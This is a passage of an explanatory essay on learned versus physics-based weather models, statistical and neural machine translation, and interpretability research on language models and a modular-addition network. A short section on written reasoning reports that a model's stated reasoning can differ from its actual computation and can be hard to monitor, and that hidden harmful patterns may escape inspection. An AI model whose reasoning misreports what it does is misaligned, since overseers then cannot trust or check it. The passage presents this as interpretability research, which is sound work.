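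Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events* describes research led from the University of Geneva in which three learned models underestimated the frequency and intensity of record heat, cold and wind, while the European Centre's physical model did better. The researchers argued that a network learns from past weather, while the laws of physics also apply to weather nobody has seen.

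Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The learned models were predicting an average over possible outcomes, while a single run of the physical model follows one possible outcome and can reach an extreme. Their paper instead compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. A learned ensemble model doesn't have to average over possible outcomes, because one member can predict 30 and another 40. The table gives the paper's results for record heat on land in 2022. The first column of figures covers forecasts up to five days ahead, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and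 0 if it didn't.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in it | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS | Observed records per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% | About 0.97 |

The physical ensemble predicted too few records before the usual statistical correction and too many after it. Both learned ensembles predicted close to the right number. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for single forecasts. It scores each forecast by the information it contains after allowing for statistical correction, and the learned model GraphCast scored better than the physical model on every variable and type of record tested.

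These results are better evidence against the complaint about forecasting skill than against the complaint about unseen weather. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever a place's temperature exceeded its maximum since 1979 for that month and hour, so a network could have learned from similar heat elsewhere or in another month.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from a network's training data and then gave it the early stages of category 5 storms. It failed to predict their strength. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could forecast them there to some extent because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. The physical equations therefore still have an advantage for cyclones stronger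 than any on record, which average scores can't measure.

### Testing a network for physics

A network can predict well without having learned the physical law, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits did. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather on situations unlike any in its training data. They started with an average winter or summer atmosphere and subtracted the small change the network would make to it at each step, so that it stayed the same. Then they added a single disturbance. The effects spread outward at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to appear all over the world at once, because nothing in the training prevented it.

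In one experiment, the researchers lowered the height of a pressure surface at a single level and left the air at rest. A physicist would expect the air to move towards the low and then turn until it circled the low. After one hour the network's winds were blowing inward at about 5 metres per second, and after six hours they ran almost parallel to the contours. In another experiment, the researchers placed weak areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic. Those with a pressure deficit of less than about 5 hPa stayed weak, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a storm that had previously grown rapidly died away, as expected, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water.

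Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. They compared its responses with textbook results rather than with those of a physical model run on the same disturbances, so the comparisons show that the responses had the right pattern but not that they had the right size.

Tiny disturbances, however, grow very differently in physical and learned models. In a physical model, the smaller an error in the starting state, the faster it grows, because it spreads from small, quick motions to large ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed that errors in learned models grow at the same slow rate however small they are.

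They also trained networks to work out past weather from today's. One produced useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, although backcasting should be practically impossible over more than a short time. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, so running the physical equations backwards magnifies every small error until the calculation fails.

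Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step behaved much more like the equations, including blowing up when run backwards, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With the 1-hour network in place of the 24-hour one, small errors grew almost as they do in a physical model, but useful forecasts lasted only 2 days instead of 9.3. (Running a network 24 times as often also gives its own mistakes more chances to build up, so the experiment with the simple equations is the better evidence.)

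On this account, the networks forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions and their errors. That helps with a five-day forecast, but an ensemble of their forecasts started from slightly different states could give a misleading idea of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

### What people can inspect

In a physical model, a scientist can switch off the line of code that cools a cell or forms a cloud and rerun the forecast. Pangu-Weather has no such line for condensation, so Hakim and Masanam could study the effect of condensation only by changing the input humidity. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, describes the learned models as a black box whose successes and failures forecasters can't explain. McNoldy says in the same piece that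 this makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable, although he rates the DeepMind model very highly.

A learned weather model is easier to check than many other networks because its outputs are physical quantities. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that the first version of AIFS misrepresented the Hadley circulation, the large loop in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The new version gets it right, but this didn't directly improve the forecast scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the mistake. They also constrained the ensemble version, for example to stop it from predicting negative rainfall. Such constraints let people correct a known fault, but they don't reveal a physical law.

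### Equations with learned parts

Parameterizations are the least certain part of a physical model, so some researchers replace them with a neural network and keep the equations of motion. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov et al., 2024) describes one such model, NeuralGCM. At each step, a conventional program calculates how winds and pressures move air on a coarse grid. A neural network then takes each vertical column of air as input and estimates the changes in temperature, humidity and wind caused by clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes.

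In earlier hybrids, researchers usually trained the network separately, on output from detailed simulations. Some of these hybrids became unstable once the network and the equations ran together. Kochkov and colleagues instead trained the network while it was connected to the equations. They ran the combined model forward over several steps, compared the result with past weather, and worked backward through the equations to calculate how each weight in the network had affected the error. The network therefore learned to compensate for the coarse grid as well as to represent clouds.

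NeuralGCM was competitive with purely learned models for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and with the European Centre's ensemble for forecasts up to fifteen days ahead. It could also simulate several decades of climate, though it did not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. The physical equations it keeps retain their meaning, and a scientist can read how much heating or drying its neural network adds to a column of air. But how the network computes those values is no clearer than how Pangu-Weather computes its forecasts.

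### Learning from the physical model

Most of these networks were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, known as a reanalysis, that came partly from a physical model. Measurements don't cover every point on the globe every hour, so the European Centre reconstructed hourly global wind and temperature since 1979 by running an older version of the IFS and repeatedly correcting it with observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and weather stations.

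The correction depends on how much the scientists trust each source. Suppose the model gives 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer gives 12°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, including the difference between the temperature at its site and that of the whole cell. The thermometer's weight is 1²/(1² + 2²), or 0.2, so the combined estimate is 10.4°C. With no observations nearby, the value comes almost entirely from the physical model.

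Daryl Kleist of NOAA, quoted by Jacobs, told reporters that learned models owe "much of the gain in skill" to training on such data. Stockfish's network similarly learned from scores that an engine had calculated, whereas real observations repeatedly correct a reanalysis towards the actual weather. A network trained on ERA5 can therefore learn how the atmosphere changed even where the physical model would have forecast it wrongly, which helps explain how it can outperform that model.

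AIFS still depends on the IFS after training, because it starts each forecast from the IFS's latest estimate of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues report that when the European Centre changed how it makes that estimate, errors in the first version's temperature forecasts rose by up to 20 per cent. They had to train the new version on examples of the changed data.

A fully independent network would have to learn from observations alone. ECMWF has built an experimental one, and Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that it reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day. The reconstruction captured storm tracks and the large-scale circulation, but its grid was much coarser and its hurricanes were too weak. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial that forecasts from observations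 in real time. ECMWF still treats ERA5 and its successor as the standard source of training data.

### Whether people understand the simulation they wrote

Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can understand a large simulation, even one built from physical equations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. A person could check any one multiplication in a weather forecast but couldn't follow all of them, so in Lipton's terms the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

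Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that scientists often can't trace a climate model's errors to single modules, even though these models are built from modules. Modules such as those for clouds, radiation and oceans exchange results at every step, so each one's behaviour depends on the others. Developers also tune them together and add patches to make them fit. If a cloud module reflects 10 units too much sunlight and a surface module absorbs 10 too many, the total comes out right, and correcting either module alone makes the whole model worse. Over the years, developers build further choices on these compromises, until the compromises are almost impossible to undo.

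Haiden and colleagues describe a milder example from the European Centre. An upgrade in 2021 increased the errors in total cloud cover but improved the forecast of sunlight, because changes in the clouds' extent and thickness offset one another. Scientists were still able to work out the cause, which suggests that interdependent modules make diagnosis harder but don't always prevent it.

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected in 2009 that opacity is nothing new, since scientists have long relied on calculations too long for one person to check. That is true, but it doesn't make the calculations easier to understand. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting an opaque simulation if it belongs to a reliable process, with tested software, expert judgement and a record of success. If their argument works, much of it applies to learned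 forecasts too, since forecasting centres test them every day against the same weather as physics-based forecasts.

Ryan O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) replies more directly to Lenhard and Winsberg, using a collection of cases to show that scientists often do find the source of an error. For example, in 2022 Jiang Zhu and colleagues investigated why an American climate model made the last ice age far too cold. They replaced its cloud modules with older versions, one at a time, and narrowed the fault to the treatment of ice in clouds. Removing an unjustified cap on the number of ice crystals and shortening the time step in that module largely eliminated the excess cooling. The same changes also lowered the model's estimate of future warming.

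This was slow work, and it depended on having earlier versions of the modules to swap in. Lenhard and Winsberg can fairly say that it might not have been possible if the modules had changed together. But a developer who suspects that Pangu-Weather handles ice clouds badly has no separate module to replace, and would have to look for the fault in the training data or retrain the network.

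## Language: from written grammars to models trained on text

Weather forecasters took their equations from physics, but nobody has found comparable equations for language. The people who first programmed computers to translate text or transcribe speech therefore wrote rules of grammar. Later researchers wrote only the form of a simple model and estimated its parameters from large collections of text. In today's language models, training determines most of the form as well.

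### Rules and dictionaries

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Later systems used larger dictionaries and more rules. To translate *une porte rouge* from French, such a program looks up each word and gets "a door red". The dictionary lists *porte* as a noun and *rouge* as an adjective, so the program applies a rule that swaps a noun with the adjective after it, and produces "a red door".

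A linguist can read every rule in a program built on a hand-written grammar and trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. But such a program needs a great many rules. In French, *une maison ancienne* is an old house, while *un ancien ministre* is a former minister, so the program needs a rule about the position of *ancien*, and many other words need rules of their own. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that researchers expected a machine to understand and produce language once they had specified all the rules, but specifying them turned out to be exceedingly difficult. Hand-written systems in other fields had similar problems. They could take experts and programmers years or even decades to build, and they became brittle as they grew.

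Speech researchers moved away from rules earlier. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others relied more on statistics and used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as the sounds a speaker intends. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state and of producing each kind of signal. Researchers choose the states and use training to set the probabilities.

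### The IBM translation models

In the late 1980s a group at IBM began to translate French into English with almost no linguistic rules. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, set out their models in full in 1993. They treated every English sentence e as a possible translation of a French sentence f, and wanted the one with the highest probability given f. By Bayes' theorem,

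P(e|f) = P(e)P(f|e)/P(f).

P(f) is the same for every English candidate, so the program only has to find the e that maximises

P(e)P(f|e).

P(e), the language model, is the probability that someone would write the English sentence e. P(f|e), the translation model, is the probability that a translator given e would produce the French sentence f. Speech recognition uses the same formula, with a recording in place of the French sentence.

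A simple language model predicts each word from the two before it. If "price of" occurs 500 times in a collection of text and "oil" comes next 40 times, the probability of "oil" after "price of" is roughly 40/500, or 0.08. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10¹⁵ possible three-word sequences, and most never occur in any collection, so the model also gives a small probability to sequences that are missing from its text.

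The simplest translation model needs a table that gives, for each English word, the probability of each French word as its translation. The program estimates these probabilities from pairs of translated sentences in which nobody has marked which words correspond, such as *la maison* with "the house" and *la porte* with "the door".

1. Make every French word equally likely as a translation of every English word.
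2. Within each pair, divide each French word among the English words in proportion to their current probabilities of producing it.
3. Add up the shares each English word has received and scale them to total 1. These are the new probabilities.
4. Repeat from step 2.

| Round | "the" → *la* | "the" → *maison* | "house" → *la* | "house" → *maison* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
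| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the first round, "the" gets half of *la* from each pair, but half of *maison* and half of *porte* from only one pair each. That makes "the" twice as likely to produce *la* as *maison*, so in the second round "house" gets two-thirds of *maison*. With more rounds, the probabilities of *la* given "the" and *maison* given "house" approach 1.

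Brown and colleagues trained their models on 1,778,620 pairs of sentences from the Canadian parliament. Here are some of the entries, with the number of French words each English word most often produces.

| English word | French words and their probabilities | Usual number of French words |
|---|---|---|
| the | *le* 0.497, *la* 0.207, *les* 0.155, *l'* 0.086 | One |
| not | *ne* 0.497, *pas* 0.442 | Two |
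| farmers | *agriculteurs* 0.442, *les* 0.418 | Two |
| oil | *pétrole* 0.558, *pétrolières* 0.138, *le* 0.054, *huile* 0.020 | One |

Anyone who knows some French can read these entries. French normally needs two words for "not", and it often has an article where English has none, so "farmers" becomes *les agriculteurs*. *Huile*, the word for cooking oil, is rare because members of parliament mostly talked about petroleum.

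A program can use the same entries to translate *le pétrole*. In a simplified version of the first model, it averages each French word's probability over the English words in the candidate translation and multiplies the results. For "the oil", *le* gets (0.497 + 0.054)/2 and *pétrole* gets (0 + 0.558)/2, and their product is about 0.077. The values of P(e) below are invented.

| Candidate | P(f\|e) | P(e), per million | Product |
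|---|---|---|---|
| the oil | 0.077 | 40 | 3.1 |
| oil | 0.030 | 60 | 1.8 |
| oil the | 0.077 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

This translation model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the oil" from "oil the", but the language model can. For this reason, Brown and colleagues translated French into English using a model that predicts the French from the English. Their translation models gave most of their probability to jumbled French, which did little harm because nobody would ask them to translate it. A model of the same kind that predicted English directly would have given most of its probability to jumbled English.

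### What people could read in the IBM models

The table has about 2.4 billion possible entries. Only about 25 million of these word pairs occurred in any pair of sentences, and training kept about 1.7 million, or 39 French words per English word. The table is decomposable in Lipton's terms because each entry has a meaning, but nobody could work through a whole translation by hand.

Brown and colleagues warned that the probabilities were not "constants of nature". An earlier version of the model, trained on 40,000 sentence pairs and a smaller vocabulary, had given *le* a probability of 0.610 as the translation of "the". The probabilities describe a particular collection of text, unlike Gauss's parameters, which described an orbit that exists whichever observations an astronomer uses.

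People still wrote the form of the models, and the group developed five, each with more realistic assumptions than the last. Later ones allowed for the positions of words, the number of French words that each English word produces, and the tendency of phrases to move as a unit. In training, the model learned facts that nobody had written. For words like those in "government's development", it gave a probability of 0.80 to placing the French noun one position before the translation of the previous word, and 0.02 to placing it one position after. It could learn this only because someone had included a parameter for the change in position.

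The written form also made the faults easy to diagnose. The models treated each spelling as a separate word, so "eat", "ate" and "eaten" were unrelated. The French verb *manger* has 39 forms. Only 13 of them appeared among almost 29 million French words, and the models contained no information about the other 26. Brown and colleagues planned to add rules for word endings, and wrote that they did not intend to replace linguistics.

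### When training also determines the features

A neural translation model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The lists start out random, and training tends to make them similar for words with similar uses, so what the network learns about one form of a verb can help with another. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. These networks predict English from French directly, one word at a time. Each prediction depends on both the French text and the English written so far, so the networks avoid the jumbled output that Brown and colleagues expected from a direct model.

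Transformers can also use context that a word table leaves out. Dhar gives two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, in one "because it was wet" and in the other "because it was tired". A French translator has to decide what "it" refers to, because French uses *il* for a chicken and *elle* for a road. The IBM table has the same entries for "it" in both sentences. A transformer can relate "it" to every other word in the sentence and use that to choose between *il* and *elle*.

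This makes the model harder to read. Dhar notes that an expert system stores each relationship in a self-contained place, while a neural network spreads it over many weights. The network has no entry for "oil" that a person could look up or change.

Large language models, which now translate along with much else, still contain many human choices.

| Part of the model | What people decide | What calculation determines |
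|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The method of splitting text and the size of the vocabulary | Which pieces of text become tokens, usually from how often they occur |
| Architecture | The transformer design and its size | The function that the finished network computes |
| Objective | A penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability | The size of the penalty on each token |
| Data | The sources, their proportions and the rules for filtering them | Often, quality scores for individual documents |
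| Later training | Example answers, rankings of answers, written principles or automatic tests | How the weights change in response |

The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The IBM group used an equivalent measure called perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty. Their model's perplexity fell to about 31 per French word, given the English sentence, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 31 equally likely words.

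Such a model learns grammar, word meanings and facts from text that people wrote for other purposes. No one writes them into the model, and training determines how the network represents them.

### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that statistics of this kind explain little about language. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained of a new notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". On this view, a model can predict what people say without explaining why languages have the structure they do. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a 2010 lecture in which he argued from the example of physics. The post mostly supports his best-known critic, Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google.

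In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig separates this complaint from Chomsky's older, technical objections. Chomsky had pointed out that "She never, ever, ever fiddles" is grammatical however many times a speaker repeats "ever", while "She never, ever, ever fiddle" is not. A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't distinguish the two once "she" is too far back. Norvig accepts this but replies that the objection applies only to that type of model. A transformer can relate the verb directly to "she" across a much longer stretch of text.

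Chomsky had also compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, with the same words in reverse order, which are ungrammatical. He argued that statistics couldn't distinguish the two because nobody had ever used either. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and got a factor of about 10,000.

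The dispute about explanation is harder to settle. Norvig thinks simple theories of language often fail because language is untidy. In Chomsky's theory, for example, a single yes-or-no setting determines whether a language lets speakers drop pronouns, as Spanish speakers do when they say *tengo hambre* ("have hunger"). English is supposed to require the pronoun, yet English speakers say "can't complain".

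Norvig also uses the spelling rule "I before E, except after C" as an example. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" alone gives the right order about 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "society" are so common. A table of letter sequences would predict spelling far better than either version of the rule, but Norvig admits it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

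Norvig makes a similar concession when he asks how many handshakes there are if each of n judges shakes hands with all the others. The formula n(n − 1)/2 and a table of answers for zero to nine judges agree in every case the table covers, so he describes them as the same theory. But he adds that the formula is more useful if Congress appoints a tenth judge. The formula gives 45 handshakes for ten judges, a case the table doesn't cover. This seems to support Chomsky, since part of the value of an explanation is that it applies to cases outside the data.

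Norvig connects the dispute with Breiman's two cultures and places Chomsky among the opponents of algorithmic modelling. He also argues that science has always valued accurate description. As evidence, he looked through recent articles in *Science* and *Cell* and judged all of them to be more about accurate modelling than insight, though he warned that he might be biased. He is more convincing than Chomsky on whether probability belongs in a theory of language. But to understand a model with billions of parameters, he proposed studying where it succeeds and fails and how well it learns from more data. That describes the model's behaviour without explaining how the model produces it.

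### Sutton's bitter lesson

Norvig spent about 14 years trying to process language with logical rules before he turned to statistics, and he saw no one switching from statistics to rules. Sutton argues from changes like this that building human knowledge into a program helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off. He says general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually do better because computation keeps getting cheaper. He calls this lesson bitter because researchers are attached to the knowledge they built in.

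Machine translation fits this pattern well, and so does chess, where Stockfish's developers eventually dropped the hand-written evaluation after adopting a network. Speech recognition fits less neatly than Sutton suggests. Harpy, the system that met the targets of the 1970s competition, depended on heavy search, but it searched a network that its builders had compiled from a hand-written grammar and pronunciation rules.

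Computer vision is a stronger counterexample, which Sutton partly concedes. In 2019 the best image networks still used convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture. People built this in because they knew an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Since then, transformers without convolution have matched or beaten such networks when trained on enough images, which supports his prediction, though the built-in knowledge still helps when there are fewer images.

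Bau concludes from the "no free lunch" theorem that people can't avoid deciding which biases a learning system should have. This doesn't rule out Sutton's position altogether, because he doesn't claim that a system can learn without biases. He wants people to build in methods of discovery and leave out what they have already discovered. But methods and discoveries are not always separate. When Liu and colleagues limited a transformer to two past positions of a planet, they changed only a general setting, but they chose it because they knew Newton's equations.

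Sutton's argument also depends on computation being the main limit. Faster computers could not have given the pneumonia project more patients, and readable models did as well on its records as more complicated ones. But the additive model became more accurate when training replaced the clinicians' ranges, as Sutton would expect.

Learned weather models overtook the physical model on many measures after training on data that the physical model had helped to produce. Sutton could reply that this dependence is temporary, and the European Centre's experiments with learning from observations alone may prove him right. But "in the long run" has no date attached, so a defender of his lesson can call any success of built-in knowledge temporary. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks a more useful question: for what range of problems does the lesson hold? The cases here suggest that it holds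 best where data are plentiful, tests are easy to run and new cases resemble old ones.

Sutton's lesson is about performance, so it doesn't answer Chomsky. Sutton considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But researchers who study trained networks still have to look for some simplification.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

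*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one input and one output. In the introductory example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

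A single unit in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of the units would be hard to read. The researchers instead took these steps.

1. They trained a second network to imitate much of the first one's internal computation. It has 30 million features, and only a few are active at a time. (A feature here is a quantity computed inside the network, not one of its inputs.)
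2. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activate them. Some respond to Texas, for example, and others become active when the next word should be a capital city.
3. For the Dallas sentence, they added correction terms wherever the imitation differed from the original. They copied from the original which earlier words the model drew on at each point.
4. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and removed weak connections.
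5. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the imitation, and the original model might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland,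 and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap shows that the information about Texas affects the answer, which a linear probe could not have shown.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on some words more than others. They report that their most consistent finding was that the mechanisms are complicated even for simple questions. Because the method often misses important steps, it can't rule out dangerous patterns nobody had thought of, as the pneumonia researchers wanted to do.

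Brown and colleagues acknowledged the strong intuition that a translator first understands the French and then expresses its meaning in English, but they left that step out of their equation. Lindsey and colleagues later asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. The model therefore represents some meanings separately from any one language, although nobody designed it to do so. English still acts as a kind of default.

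The model also sometimes prepares words well before it produces them. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a line ending in "habit". When the researchers activated features for a word they chose in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. Training a network to predict the next word can thus produce more than a table of which word follows which, although the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

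### Representations a model can put into words

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. Reading this text is much easier than tracing features, but the text may not describe the actual computation. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds two numbers doesn't match the steps in its attribution graph. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

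In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another way to look inside a model, the Jacobian lens. It is designed to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each internal quantity would change each output. Bownds (2026) writes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens averages such effects on later output over many contexts.

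Averaging helps distinguish a general connection from one that depends on the text. Suppose strengthening one pattern of activity raises the score for "Texas" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three texts. The average is 0.4, which suggests a general connection with Texas. If another pattern raises the score by 0.5 in one text, lowers it by 0.5 in the next and has no effect in the third, the average is zero. Unlike a linear probe, this method takes its labels from the words the model can produce, so nobody has to name a quantity in advance.

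Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations they found the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that it lies in a band of intermediate layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the available part to a plan about where to shop, which a person can describe, and the automatic part to the control of breathing.

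The comparison needs some caution because Anthropic studied its own model and invited the outside comments it published, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

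Someone checking a model could use the lens to find a concept that affects later output but never appears in the written reasoning. The lens would not reveal everything, because much of the model's processing takes place outside the J-space. A harmful pattern like the asthma rule could influence an answer without taking a form that the model could put into words.

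## Arithmetic inside trained networks: recovering a formula nobody wrote

An attribution graph traces how a language model reached a single answer. Researchers have recovered a formula that covers every answer a much smaller network can give. This network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, an operation called addition modulo 113. Clocks work modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. The task is small enough for researchers to check every possible input.

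### A late jump in accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that networks trained on small tasks like this could learn the training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, some of the networks began to get the new ones right too, a change the researchers called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inside of such a network to find out what had changed. It was a transformer with one layer of attention followed by 512 units, and it had roughly 226,000 weights. It received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other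 pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### Numbers as angles

The algorithm they found places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and full turns drop out, just as multiples of 113 drop out of the remainder. For each possible answer c to the sum of a and b, the network computes a score close to

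cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

added up over several values of k. Here p is 113, and k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer.

With p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7 and the remainder is 2. The table gives the cosines for two frequencies.

| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Total |
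|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to find the answer here, but using two puts its score much further above the others. That larger gap matters more when p is 113, because at k = 1 an answer that is off by one has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

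A network can't add angles directly, so it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network represents each input by its cosine and sine at the five frequencies, and the attention layer and the 512 units combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum. A similar rule brings in each possible answer c, whose cosine and sine never change and so can serve as fixed weights in the last step.

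### Evidence for the formula

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything inside the network was periodic. When they split its representation of the numbers into waves, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers used five of these six. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

For every pair of inputs, the network scores 113 possible answers, which makes more than 1.4 million scores in all. The formula, a sum of five cosines with one fitted coefficient for each, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores.

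A good fit doesn't prove that the network works this way, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of it. The table shows the average penalty, −ln p, where p is now the probability the network assigned to the right answer.

| Change to the network | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' outputs with fitted waves | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
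| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from the units' combined output | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a penalty of about 4.73, so the network did worse than chance when the five frequencies were removed. When everything else was removed instead, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed. Together these results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because they show that the network depends on these frequencies and almost nothing else.

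*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) later applied the same pair of tests to small models trained on modular addition and subtraction, and again found that five wave components were both necessary and sufficient.

### How the formula formed

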